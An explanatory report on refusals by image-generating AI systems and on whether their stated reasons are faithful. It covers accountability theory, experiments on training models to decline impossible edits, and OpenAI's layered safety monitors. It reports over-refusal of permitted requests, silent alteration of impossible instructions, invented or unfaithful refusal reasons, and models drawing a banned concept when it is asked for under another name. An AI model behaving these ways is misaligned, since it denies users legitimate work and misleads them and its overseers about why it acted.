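# Accountability of generative multimodal systems: when a model explains why it refused

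## What it means for a model to give a reason

Generative multimodal systems accept text and images from a user and produce text and images in return. Developers usually assemble them from several parts. A chat model, which is a language model, responds to the user and passes image requests to an image generator. Separate models called safety classifiers label whether a request or a picture violates the developer's policy. These systems sometimes decline a request, often with a reason. Machine learning, philosophy and the study of public administration each offer ways to examine whether that reason is the real one and who is accountable for it.

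Suppose a woman uploads a holiday photograph of her father standing on a beach in swimming trunks and asks the system to turn the grey sky behind him into a sunset. Instead of a picture, she gets a message saying that the edit "violates our content policy" because the photograph shows a public figure. The case is invented, but the request is ordinary. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document for one commercial product, lists changes to an image's setting, style and composition among the things users can do. OpenAI also describes several points where that product can stop a request. The system may refuse it before it reaches the image generator, a monitoring model may block the text or the uploaded picture, and the same monitor may block the finished image. In a product built this way, any of these could have happened to the woman's request, and she could not tell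 which from the message.

A refusal is any case where the system does not deliver what the user asked for because of a rule, a safety judgement or a stated impossibility. This deliberately broad definition covers a chat model that declines in conversation, a filter that blocks a finished picture, and a reply that the dog the user wants to remove does not appear in the photograph. It excludes server faults. The refusal message is whatever words the user receives with the refusal, which may not include a reason.

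### Four questions about a refusal message

The sentence about the public figure raises four separate questions.

1. Was the refusal right under the rules?
2. Does the cited rule exist?
3. Are the stated facts about the request or the image true?
4. Did that rule and those facts produce the refusal?

Whether the refusal was right depends on the developer's policy and on the photograph; the wording of the message has no bearing on it. If the policy permits a new sky in anybody's holiday picture, the woman has met an over-refusal, which is the refusal of a request that the system's own rules allow. (The question takes the rules as they stand. She might also think that they are bad rules, which is a different complaint.)

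If the developer has published its policy, readers can check whether the cited rule exists. The policy might forbid only deceptive pictures of public figures, in which case the general ban cited in the message doesn't exist. The woman is best placed to check the facts stated in the message, since she knows that her father is a retired plumber. But she can't easily find out what caused the refusal. A classifier might have labelled the swimming trunks as nudity and returned a block without a reason, and the chat model might then have generated one that usually accompanies blocked photographs of people. She would still see the same message.

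An answer to one of these questions may not settle the others. A developer could check a thousand refusals against the policy, find every one correct, and still not know whether the messages named the features that caused the refusals. The woman can prove that her father is not a public figure, but if a face-matching filter confused him with a senator, the message is false and still indicates what went wrong. A chat model can also follow a rule that the written policy doesn't contain. It may have learned in training to decline every photograph of a well-known face, although the policy forbids only deceptive ones.

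### Explanation and justification

An explanation of a refusal is an account of what brought it about, while a justification is an account of why it was right or permitted. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*. They define an explanation as a description of how somebody or something made a decision, and a justification as reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to the people it affects.

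Their running example is a bank whose model estimates the probability that a loan applicant will default. The bank rejects anyone whose score exceeds a threshold. To explain a single score, an analyst can use a feature-attribution method, which splits the score into contributions:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the score for applicant x, φ₀ is the model's average output, and each other φ is the amount that one feature of the applicant adds to or subtracts from that average. One applicant has a low income, two recent defaults and a stable job. The average is 0.4, the income adds 0.2, the defaults add 0.3 and the job subtracts 0.1, which gives 0.8, and the bank refuses the loan. This is quite a good explanation, because the applicant learns what pushed the score up and by how much. But the sum doesn't help decide whether a bank should hold a low income against a borrower, or whether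 it set the threshold correctly.

The reverse also happens. A developer might defend the refusal of the beach photograph by citing a privacy rule that does cover it, even though no component of the system applied it. The defence could be sound, but the woman would still not know why she didn't get a picture.

Accounts differ on how explanation and justification are related, and *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) observes that AI researchers have not agreed on a definition of either. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe the actual process behind it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which starts from legal practice, treats the explanation as part of the justification. If an explanation is part of any justification, then a false account of what produced a refusal undermines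 the justification for it. If the two are independent, a developer can justify a refusal with considerations that played no role in it. *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) goes partway toward this second view, arguing that understanding why a decision is correct matters more than seeing into the algorithm.

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Many early expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules, explained their decisions by reciting those rules. Developers came to see this as inadequate and added arguments for why a given decision made sense. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reports the claim that these justifications improved adoption, and the concern that they can drift towards persuasion. The early programs had at least probably applied the rules they recited. A modern refusal message often takes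 the same form, citing a rule and a fact that falls under it, but without the same connection to the computation that produced the refusal.

That form carries a commitment. *The Case Against Explainability* cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's point that people who give a reason for a decision typically provide a rule or principle broader than the decision itself. If the beach photograph violates the policy because it shows a public figure, then a photograph of another public figure should violate it too, and the same beach photograph with the father cropped out should be allowed. A message that cites only "our content policy", with no rule and no fact, commits the developer to almost nothing and gives the user little to check.

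### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

The word "reason" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three roles a reason can play. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which somebody acts. An explanatory reason is a fact that explains why they acted, whether or not it favoured the action or guided the person.

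A person's normative and motivating reasons can be the same or different. Suppose a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks that will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for the tax. If she introduces it for that purpose, reducing child obesity is also her motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband owns a company that sells low-sugar drinks. There would still be a normative reason for the tax, but it would not be her motivating reason.

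Othello's killing of Desdemona shows how explanatory reasons differ from motivating and normative ones. He kills her because, as he sees it, she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, but it never happened, so it cannot be a normative reason, even if infidelity could ever count in favour of murder. Strictly, the killing is explained by the fact that he believed she was unfaithful, not by the infidelity itself.

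A similar case arises when a filter labels a retired plumber as a senator. The woman reads that the photograph shows a public figure, which is untrue. The accurate statement would be that a filter classified the man as a public figure. People use these two statements interchangeably in everyday speech without harm, but the difference matters a good deal to someone who wants to contest a refusal, because she can learn from the accurate version that a filter made a classification, which may be wrong and which she can dispute.

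The concept of a normative reason applies easily to refusals. If an edited picture could mislead voters, that counts in favour of refusing to make it. But a stronger reason can outweigh it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the embarrassment it will cause somebody may be a stronger reason to keep quiet. A refusal message that names one consideration against a request therefore does not establish that refusing was right all things considered. Policy writers often do this weighing in advance, for example by making exceptions for satire or news.

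Motivating reasons are harder to apply to models. Most accounts require that the agent at least believe the consideration on which they act, and it is far from clear that a classifier that turns a picture into a score believes anything. The notion better fits the people who write the policy. A company may ban edited pictures of politicians because such pictures deceive the public, or because its lawyers fear a lawsuit, and like the two ministers it would end up with the same rule either way. For the system itself, "operative reason" is a safer, more neutral term. It means the feature of the request, image, conversation or rule that actually produced the refusal. An operative reason is a kind of explanatory reason, and the term does not imply that the system has beliefs or intentions.

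### Correct, plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation of a refusal can be correct, plausible or faithful, and readers easily confuse the three. It is correct if the rule it states exists and the facts it states are true, whether or not they produced the decision. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it states the reason that produced the decision.

Two variations on the beach photograph show that correctness, plausibility and faithfulness are separate properties. Suppose that the father was once a government minister, that the policy forbids edits to pictures of former ministers, and that his daughter finds the message convincing, but that the block came from a classifier that labelled his swimming trunks as nudity. The explanation is then correct and plausible but unfaithful. Suppose instead that he is a plumber whom a face filter labelled as a minister.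 The explanation is then faithful, because his supposed fame did cause the refusal, but it is incorrect, and his daughter finds it implausible.

If she believes the unfaithful explanation, she will crop out her father's face and try again, and the system will refuse again, although a shirt would have solved the problem. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases its definition of faithfulness on prediction, so someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better able to tell what the model will do with similar inputs.

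The current distinction between plausible and faithful explanations comes largely from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They use plausibility to mean how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness to mean how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Their example is a system in which one component makes predictions and a second, trained on explanations that people wrote, generates text to explain them. The second component learns to sound like a person explaining something, but nothing in its training ties its text to what the first component did, so they conclude that there is no guarantee of faithfulness. An image product in which a filter refuses and a chat model writes the message is rather similar, at least when the chat model has no information about why the filter acted.

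Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge will rely on it. A convincing explanation discourages further inquiry even when little is at stake, as in the sunset example, and users also bring these systems requests that matter more to them.

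A correct explanation does not necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), on models that answer questions about images, uses a definition by the computer scientist Oana-Maria Camburu, who warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a sound argument for the right answer. A model can reach the answer one way and offer a sound argument based on different reasoning. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) make a related point about research on hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements. That research tests whether explanations agree with the facts, and good results do not show whether the explanations reflect the model's own reasoning.

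People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation, and that when they rate explanations they are rating plausibility. Proof that an explanation helps its readers does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words that mattered to a prediction, but is designed to highlight random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted content words accompany right answers, yet every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on. By the same argument, a survey in which users call refusal messages clear and reasonable would not show whether the messages are faithful.

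*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, could make the model's explanations less faithful. Raters can see whether a stated reason is polite and sensible, but not whether it actually determined the model's answer.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) quotes an earlier survey as saying that the field has no consistent and formal definition of faithfulness, only the loose idea of accuracy to the model's reasoning. Not much had changed by 2026, when *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* noted that researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and so rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies the process it describes and must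 therefore depart from it on some inputs, so a search for counter-examples will always succeed. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and range of inputs.

Refusal messages may be an easier case than most explanations. A refusal message names a rule and perhaps one or two facts, and whether those led to the refusal is a narrower question than whether a whole chain of reasoning is accurate. The answer can still be a matter of degree, since a system's messages could be largely faithful for requests about weapons and largely unfaithful for photographs of people.

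### Accountability as a relation

A faithful explanation does not by itself make anybody accountable. Part of the trouble is that people often use "accountability" as a general term of praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about European public institutions, Bovens (2007) complains that the word has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposes a narrower definition, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum may ask questions and reach a verdict, which can have consequences for the actor. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office.

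In an episode of accountability, the actor first informs the forum about what it did, usually with explanations and justifications if something has gone wrong. The forum then questions the actor about the adequacy of the information or the legitimacy of the conduct, and passes judgement. Consequences may follow, ranging from a fine to bad publicity. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because a forum may also reward an actor, and because an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still be very effective in getting redress for people. But he insists that consequences must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information.

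Other writers divide accountability in much the same way. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* starts with a requirement to give reasons, which it calls answerability, and then moves to debate. Tajouri and colleagues report a definition in which an agent must justify its decisions and may face sanctions if the justifications prove inadequate. AI research has sometimes used the term in a less demanding sense. In *Accountable Textual-Visual Chat Learns to Reject Human Instructions in Image Re-creation*, Zhang and Liu (2023) call an image model accountable if it answers yes or no to an instruction and adds an explanation when the answer is no.

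By Bovens's standard, a refusal message completes at most the first stage of accountability, informing, and may not do even that. He requires an account to include explanation and justification, and the actor to be obliged to give it. "This violates our content policy" offers very little explanation or justification, and a developer who attaches such sentences as a courtesy has no obligation to the woman with the beach photograph. If the message is unfaithful, she has received an account of something that did not happen. Publishing the whole policy would help her, but Bovens holds that accountability requires scrutiny by a particular forum as well as transparency.

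The woman can type a further question and the chat model will reply, but whether she is then questioning the actor depends on who the actor is. A chat model cannot pay a fine or lose its job, and it may have no access to what the filter did. Some people wrote the policy, others trained the classifier, and others trained the chat model to phrase its refusals, so an outsider cannot easily establish who contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. One solution he describes is to treat the organisation as the actor and hold it to account for the joint result, so the forum does not have to find the responsible individual. Under this approach, the developer is the actor in the case of the beach photograph. The woman would then need a person or body that can require the developer to answer, judge the answer, and impose some consequence if the answer is bad.

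## Training an image model to refuse and say why

In 2023, Zhang and Liu built an image model that could refuse a request and explain why, which was their definition of an accountable model. As far as they knew, nobody had raised the issue of accountability before for systems that converse in both text and pictures. Their model is now obsolete, but the experiment is unusually easy to study because the researchers knew the right answer to every request, and a single network accepted or refused it, drew the picture and wrote the reason.

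### Coloured blocks and fruit

In the accountable text-based visual re-creation (ATVC) task, a model receives a picture and an instruction, such as to put a small grey cylinder on top of a large yellow cube. It must either return an altered picture with the words "No problem" or decline and give a reason.

Most of the data are synthetic. CLEVR-ATVC contains computer-rendered scenes of three to six cubes, spheres and cylinders in various sizes, colours and materials. Each instruction is to swap two objects' colours or positions, or to put one object on top of or under another. The program that rendered the scenes also generated the instructions and correct answers, producing 619,741 training pairs and 5,000 test requests. For Fruit-ATVC, five researchers arranged fruit, plates, bowls and bottles by hand and photographed them with their phones. The paper's abstract gives this dataset's size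 as 50,000, but its data section lists only 27,503 training pairs and 1,872 test pairs.

An instruction "cannot be done" if it mentions an object that is not in the picture. The correct answer then follows a template, such as "This action cannot be done. Because there is no large yellow metal cube." An instruction is "forbidden" if it would leave an object resting on a sphere, either by putting the sphere under the object or by putting the object on top of the sphere. Zhang and Liu chose these prohibitions with the laws of physics in mind, so "forbidden" has little to do here with harm or a content policy. The fruit test set has no forbidden requests.

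When a request breaks the sphere rule and also mentions missing objects, the template requires the model to cite the rule and then list all of those objects.

### The answer comes last

The method has two stages. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and reconstruct them, first turns each picture into a 32 × 32 grid of codes from a codebook of 8,192 entries. A picture thus becomes a string of 1,024 discrete symbols, which a language model can predict in the same way as words. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learns to continue one long sequence: the query T, the input picture V, the new picture M and the answer A. It predicts each symbol from the ones before it, so the probability of its output is

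p(M, A | T, V) = p(M | T, V) × p(A | T, V, M)

By this formula, the model produces all 1,024 codes of a new picture before the first word of its answer, even when the answer is a refusal. A refused request has no correct picture to train on, so for these requests Zhang and Liu ignored the model's errors on the picture and trained it only on the rest of the sequence. They had also tried a black picture and the unchanged input as targets, but both worked much worse.

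This makes it hard to say that the model decides to refuse and therefore doesn't draw. Training never taught it to withhold a picture. The answer is the only part of the output where training separates a refusal from compliance, and there the verdict comes before the reason:

p(A | T, V, M) = p(verdict | T, V, M) × p(reason | T, V, M, verdict)

The model writes its refusal before its reason, so the written reason cannot have influenced the verdict, although the information behind it may have. This order is compatible with two explanations. The model may have detected that the yellow cube was missing while it processed the picture, and based both the verdict and the reason on that. Or it may have refused because of a vague mismatch between the words and the picture, and then selected a likely object to name.

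The answer can also depend on the new picture. In training, an executable request came with a correct edited picture in those 1,024 positions, but Zhang and Liu do not say what filled them when the model was supposed to refuse. If it was a recognisable filler, the model could have learned to use it to decide whether to refuse, and it would not have had that cue at test time, when it generated its own codes. This is speculation, but it would help explain why the model missed so many impossible requests.

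### How often the reasons were right

The table gives the results for requests that the model should have refused. An answer has the right type if it correctly says "cannot be done" or "forbidden". The last column gives the share of answers with the right type that also have the right reason.

| Requests | Number | Right type | Right type and reason | Right reason among right types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
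| Blocks, "forbidden" | 1,341 | 99.7% | 58.2% | 58% |
| Blocks, "cannot" | 1,997 | 49.4% | 46.5% | 94% |
| Fruit, "cannot" | 922 | 77.2% | 25.0% | 32% |

The differences come largely from what the model had to read from the picture. The model almost always recognised block requests, which it could do without looking at the picture because the wording alone makes them forbidden. To give the complete reason for refusing, it also had to check which of the mentioned objects were missing. In one of the paper's examples, it cites the sphere rule correctly but adds that two objects are missing, while the correct answer lists none.

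For "cannot" requests about blocks, the model had to search the picture before it could refuse, and it failed about half the time. When it detected a problem, it nearly always named the right objects. This would be expected if finding the missing object and refusing were the same step, so it is some indirect evidence that these explanations were faithful.

In the fruit results, by contrast, the model detected impossible requests more often but usually gave the wrong reason. When an instruction to swap two fruits is impossible, there are three possible reasons: the first fruit is missing, the second is missing, or both are. A model that detected a problem and picked one of these reasons at random would be right about a third of the time, and this model did about as well. When asked to remove a bottle, it answered that there was no kiwi and no bottle, although the request had not mentioned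 a kiwi. It seems to have detected that the request did not match the photograph without identifying what was missing. The cause may be the much smaller training set or the messier photographs.

The model also refused requests it should have carried out. It correctly answered only 71.6% of executable block requests and 78.3% of executable fruit requests. One instruction was to put a purple sphere on top of a cylinder, which the rules allow. The model replied that it was forbidden to put the sphere under an object, which is a real rule but not one the request broke.

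The model also edited images poorly. Human raters judged 58% of its edits wrong on each dataset, and only 25.9% of the block edits and 12.8% of the fruit edits perfect.

The paper's overall scores are less useful than these columns. In its worked examples, a refusal of the right type with the wrong reason earns half the marks for text. Applying that rule to the block results and weighting by the number of requests gives about 64%, but the paper reports 66.2%. The mix of requests is also puzzling, because Zhang and Liu say about six in ten instructions are executable, but only 1,662 of the 5,000 block test requests are.

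### What a match with the stored answer shows

Zhang and Liu scored answers by comparing them word for word with the stored ones, but accepted missing objects listed in any order. For the blocks, a program wrote the stored answers using only the scene and the instruction. A match therefore shows that an explanation is correct but not that it is faithful, since the stored answer would be the same whatever the model had responded to.

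Suppose the model had learned a shortcut and refused whenever an instruction mentioned a colour that appeared nowhere in the picture. If asked to put something on a large yellow metal cube in a scene with nothing yellow, it would refuse, say there was no large yellow metal cube, and get full marks, even though the missing colour, rather than the missing cube, had caused the refusal.

A counterfactual test, which changes one feature of the input and checks whether the decision and the stated reason change with it, could detect this. The block dataset records the coordinates of every object, so it should have been cheap to render a scene again with one addition. A researcher could collect every refusal that blamed a single missing object X, render the scene again with X in an empty spot, and render it a third time with a different object Z there instead. The quantity of interest is

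effect = P(accept | X added) − P(accept | Z added)

If the effect is near zero, the refusals did not depend specifically on the absence of X. The comparison with Z is necessary because any change to the picture might reverse a borderline decision. Even if the model were perfectly faithful, it could realistically score only about 0.7, because it accepted only 71.6% of the executable block requests.

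The choice of Z matters. If adding a small yellow sphere turns the refusal into "No problem", the model was responding to the color yellow. When a request involves two missing objects, the researcher can also add just one of them. The model should still refuse, but its explanation should mention only the object that is still missing.

For forbidden requests, the researcher would change the wording. Replacing "sphere" with "cube", in a scene that contains a matching cube, should end the refusal, but adding the missing objects to the scene should not. Since the model recognised 99.7% of these requests, the wording probably caused nearly all of the refusals. In those cases, the objects that the template requires the model to list are indeed missing, but they didn't cause the refusal, because the model would have refused anyway. An answer that gave only the wording as the reason would have lost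 marks.

### Learning to decline impossible edits

Zhang and Liu also trained a version of their model on a single action, "put on top", with no answers or refusals. When the instruction mentioned a blue cube that was not in the picture, the model generated one. They concluded that a model without such rules in its training data may invent objects to satisfy an instruction.

Much more capable models still rarely refuse impossible requests. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight unified models, which read and draw pictures within one network. Its benchmark contains 1,050 pairs of closely related requests, one possible and one impossible. None of the models refused more than 1.7% of the impossible requests. UniREdit-BAGEL, the best editor among them, completed 68.4% of the possible edits and refused 0.4% of the impossible ones.

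Two annotators read the reasoning text that five of these models wrote before drawing. Each model went ahead without acknowledging the problem in at least 96.8% of cases. One request was to dry out the third pond from the left in a picture with a single pond. In some responses, the model planned the edit as if there were three ponds, and in others it dried the only pond without mentioning the mismatch. The second outcome is a silent alteration, in which the system delivers something other than what the user asked for without telling them. One model, SenseNova-U1.0, silently dropped the impossible part of the instruction in 48.1% of its responses.

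The training data may explain part of this. Developers often remove impossible instructions instead of teaching a model how to respond to them. *Learning to Follow Object-Centric Image Editing Instructions Faithfully* (2023) used ChatGPT to judge from a caption whether an edit made sense, and removed those that didn't from its editing data. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) similarly checks that the object named in an instruction exists in the picture, and discards instructions that never pass. Filtering is a sensible way to get clean examples, but an editor trained only on such data has no examples of impossible requests or refusals to learn from.

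Telling a model that it may refuse helps only a little. Shi and colleagues added a sentence to every request telling the model that, if no solution existed, it should say so and explain why. BAGEL, an earlier model related to the best editor, then refused 55.0% of the impossible requests, but also 28.9% of the possible ones.

Training worked far better. Shi and colleagues created VisTA-BAGEL by further training UniREdit-BAGEL on 38,224 pairs of possible and impossible requests. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 proposed and checked the impossible instructions. Kimi K3 wrote the explanations for them, and both models reviewed the explanations for everyday scenes. VisTA-BAGEL refused 93.0% of the impossible requests in the benchmark and only 0.8% of the possible ones. A control model trained only on the possible requests refused 0.3% of the impossible ones. VisTA-BAGEL also completed 74.3% of the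 possible edits, and learning to refuse did not make it a worse editor.

The training objective is close to the one from 2023. Leaving aside how Shi and colleagues average over examples, it is

loss = text loss + F × image loss

where F is 1 for a possible request and 0 for an impossible one, so a refusal again carries no loss on the picture. But they reversed the order of the output. VisTA-BAGEL writes its reasoning first, then either draws or ends with a marker that stops it from drawing. The reason can now affect the verdict, because the model has the written reason in front of it when it decides.

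An ablation suggests that including reasons in the training data improves the model's decisions about when to refuse. Shi and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the refusal examples with generic statements that mentioned neither the picture nor the instruction, and trained the model again. Refusals of impossible requests fell from 93.0% to 80.1%. For requests to find a path through an unsolvable maze, they fell from 96.0% to 41.3%. Mazes unsurprisingly suffered most, since it is hard to tell whether a maze has a solution without tracing it. The experiment doesn't show that the reason in any particular response produced the refusal. Testing that would require altering the finished model's reasoning and seeing whether its verdict changed.

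The mazes also provide a counterfactual test of the model's decision to refuse. Both mazes in a pair come with the same instruction and differ in a single cell, which is open in one and a wall in the other. VisTA-BAGEL drew a correct path in 88.0% of the solvable mazes and refused 96.0% of the unsolvable ones, so it must have handled both mazes correctly in at least 84% of the pairs. Its decisions therefore depend on whether the path is open. The benchmark does not report whether the model's stated reason also changes when the wall moves.

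The reasons were mostly correct. Annotators found the verified reason in 91.8% of all responses to impossible requests, or about 99% of the refusals. The comparable shares in 2023 were 94%, 58% and 32%, though the two papers used different tasks and scored the reasons differently. As before, the training explanations came from outside the model. Kimi K3 explained why the request was impossible, but it could not have explained what went on inside the image model, which had not yet learned to refuse. This kind of training rewards explanations that describe the picture correctly, and any faithfulness to the model's internal process is a by-product.

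Refusal also carried over to a kind of task the model had not trained on. A version that never saw a maze during this training refused 94.0% of the unsolvable mazes, although it solved only 48.0% of the solvable ones. Shi and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences between versions mean little.

Researchers disagree about whether a model should respond to an impossible edit with words. *SpotEdit* (2025), another editing benchmark, includes requests that mention an absent object, and the correct response is to return the picture unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-4o did worst on two of the benchmark's four measures of failure. Shi and colleagues do not count an unchanged picture as declining. Their rule is better for the user, who cannot tell from an unchanged picture whether the system refused, failed or misunderstood the request.

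Robotics researchers have borrowed the idea of training on explained refusals. *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (2025) presents a model that controls a robot arm. For its training data, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote commands that the arm could not carry out in a given scene, along with replies explaining why. Some commands name an absent object, as the "cannot" requests did, and others require a movement that the arm's joints do not allow.

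VisTA-BAGEL has therefore superseded the 2023 model for impossible edits, and almost any current product has superseded it for ordinary editing. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst 96.7 out of 100 for keeping the rest of a picture consistent and 67.6 for carrying out instructions that require reasoning.

### Forbidden edits

The "forbidden" half of the 2023 work has no equally direct successor. VisTA-BAGEL learned to decline only requests it could not carry out. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) describes safety research on unified models as limited and notes that benchmarks of ability may count a safety refusal as a failed task. If so, training a model to refuse harmful edits may lower its score.

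Several newer benchmarks record whether a system refuses unsafe requests, but their measures are too coarse to judge its reasons. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tests deployed image editors on 5,940 combinations of picture and instruction, but counts refusals and errors together when measuring over-refusal. *UniSAFE* (2026) separates requests that the surrounding system blocks from those that the model declines in words. It detects these verbal refusals by searching the first 20 characters of the output for phrases such as "I cannot", so a refusal would get the same score whether its reason was true, false or missing.

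The closest parallel to the distinction between "cannot" and "forbidden" comes from work on models that give text answers to questions about pictures. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) sorts refusals into those that cite a lack of visual evidence, those that cite safety, and generic ones that cite neither. These labels record what kind of reason the model gave, but they don't identify what caused the refusal.

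A rule that a model learns in words may also not govern what it draws. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to reproduce nine film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them. The pictures failed about 6% of the requirements for an accurate copy, and the descriptions failed 45%. They then trained two open models to draw invented people when given their names. The models drew the right hair and eyes but did little better than chance when asked about these features in text.

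In another case study, Aerni and colleagues found that a model could refuse to draw an unsafe concept under its common name but still draw it when the request used an unrelated expression for it. If a developer's rule forbids the concept but the model has learned to refuse only the name, a message that cites the rule is correct but misleading about what the model responded to. This could also be true of the model behind Zhang and Liu's 99.7% result, because every forbidden request in their data used the word "sphere" and they did not report results for requests that used "ball" instead.

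## Which part of an image product refuses, and which part explains

In a commercial image product, unlike in Zhang and Liu's single network, the model that writes the refusal message may not be the one that stopped the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, is useful for tracing a refusal through such a product because it gives separate counts for the checks on prompts and the checks on pictures. OpenAI has since released Images 2.5, in September, and ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT Can Now Create Animated GIFs And Retain Reference Images* (2026) reports the launch of Images 2.6 on 4 November. For Images 2.5, OpenAI describes the same basic stages but reports only what the system as a whole blocked.

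### Three places where a request can stop

OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* describes how developers can give a chat model, such as GPT-6 Astra, a separate image model as a tool. The chat model can choose whether to draw something new or edit a picture already in the conversation. ChatGPT probably works in much the same way, since the system card also refers to an image generation tool.

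When the woman asks for a sunset behind her father on the beach, the chat model could decline without calling the image tool. Such a refusal comes from the model's training. Otherwise, the request goes through up to three checks.

The first check comes before the request reaches the image model. In Images 2.0, OpenAI uses text classifiers here, so this check presumably covers her words but not her photograph. The chat model has the same words and could make a reasonable guess at what the classifier flagged, but it could only guess, because a classifier normally returns a label or a score without identifying the words that produced it. In Images 2.5, OpenAI replaced these classifiers with checks by a language model. Such a model could in principle write out its reason, but OpenAI does not say whether it does, or whether the chat model receives it.

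At the second check, a monitor examines all the text and pictures that go into the image generation tool. The monitor is a multimodal model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies. It receives the beach photograph, which the chat model has normally received too, but the two models can interpret it differently. If the monitor mistakes the retired plumber for a senator and the chat model does not, the chat model has to explain a decision based on something it did not detect.

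For Images 2.5, OpenAI added a combined analysis of the uploaded picture and the prompt, meant to catch malicious edits. A harmless photograph and a harmless sentence can together amount to a request for a forbidden edit, so a refusal message that cites only one of them would leave out part of the reason.

The third check takes place after the image model has finished, when the monitor examines the new picture and can block it before the user sees it. Suppose the image model, while repainting the sky, also made the swimming trunks much smaller. The woman did not ask for this and cannot dispute it, since she never sees the picture. The chat model may not receive the picture either. The reason for the refusal is then a feature of the picture the system made, and nobody could discover it by studying her request.

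In the system card, OpenAI does not say what any of these checks returns to the chat model. It might be the monitor's full reasoning, a policy category, or just a notice that the tool failed. If the chat model receives only a notice of failure, any specific reason it writes is a guess, even if it has been trained to be truthful in other respects. That could explain users' complaints about invented reasons. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer alludes to "say nothing" tool errors in ChatGPT, which may mean that the error includes an instruction not to discuss the block. This is weak evidence, because the developer doesn't quote such an error.

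An image product can refuse a request for reasons found in neither the prompt nor the image. In the card for an earlier image generator, OpenAI (2025) describes extra limits for users it believes are under 18. Two people could therefore send the same request and get different results, partly because of the estimate of each user's age.

According to Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), a news report on Images 2.6, OpenAI warns that an animated GIF can break the rules through its motion or the order of its frames even if each frame is acceptable on its own. OpenAI applies some stricter rules to GIFs than to still pictures, and admits that such violations remain hard to detect. A refusal message that blamed a single frame could therefore give the wrong reason, since the problem may be the motion or the order of the frames.

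### When two checks would both have refused

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 on 3,112 prompts that it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. Instant mode, which draws without the extra reasoning and tools of thinking mode, produced 685 pictures that an automated grader judged to violate the policy. (The grader made ten judgements, and OpenAI used the consensus.) For each of the 685, OpenAI then recorded whether the prompt layer would have caught it and whether the image layer would have caught it. The prompt layer caught 529, the image layer caught 598, and at least one of them caught 658. The overlap follows by subtraction:

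caught by both = 529 + 598 − 658 = 469

The same arithmetic works for thinking mode.

| Violating pictures | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the prompt layer alone | 60 | 49 |
| Caught by the image layer alone | 129 | 184 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Total | 685 | 464 |

The totals for thinking mode come from 6,944 attempts, because it produced so few violations on the first run that OpenAI repeated the prompts.

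These counts describe what each layer would have done on its own, but in the live product the order matters too. If the prompt layer corresponds to the check before generation, as its name suggests, it would have stopped 529 of the 658 requests before the system drew anything. The image layer would have stopped the other 129 afterwards. Those 129 refusals are awkward for a chat model to explain, because a safety model had already examined the prompt without flagging it and the problem showed up only in the finished picture. A chat model that looks for the problem in the user's words is examining the wrong evidence. In thinking mode, this would apply to 184 of the 406 pictures caught, or 45%.

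The 469 pictures that both layers caught raise a different problem. A common way to identify a cause is to remove it and see whether the outcome changes. If OpenAI switched off either layer, the other would still block all 469, so neither layer was necessary. Without the prompt layer, only 60 of the 529 pictures it caught would have reached a user. In a sense, then, it made no difference to the other 89%, but that describes those refusals poorly because the prompt layer would have acted first each time. Philosophers call it pre-emption when one sufficient cause acts before another can.

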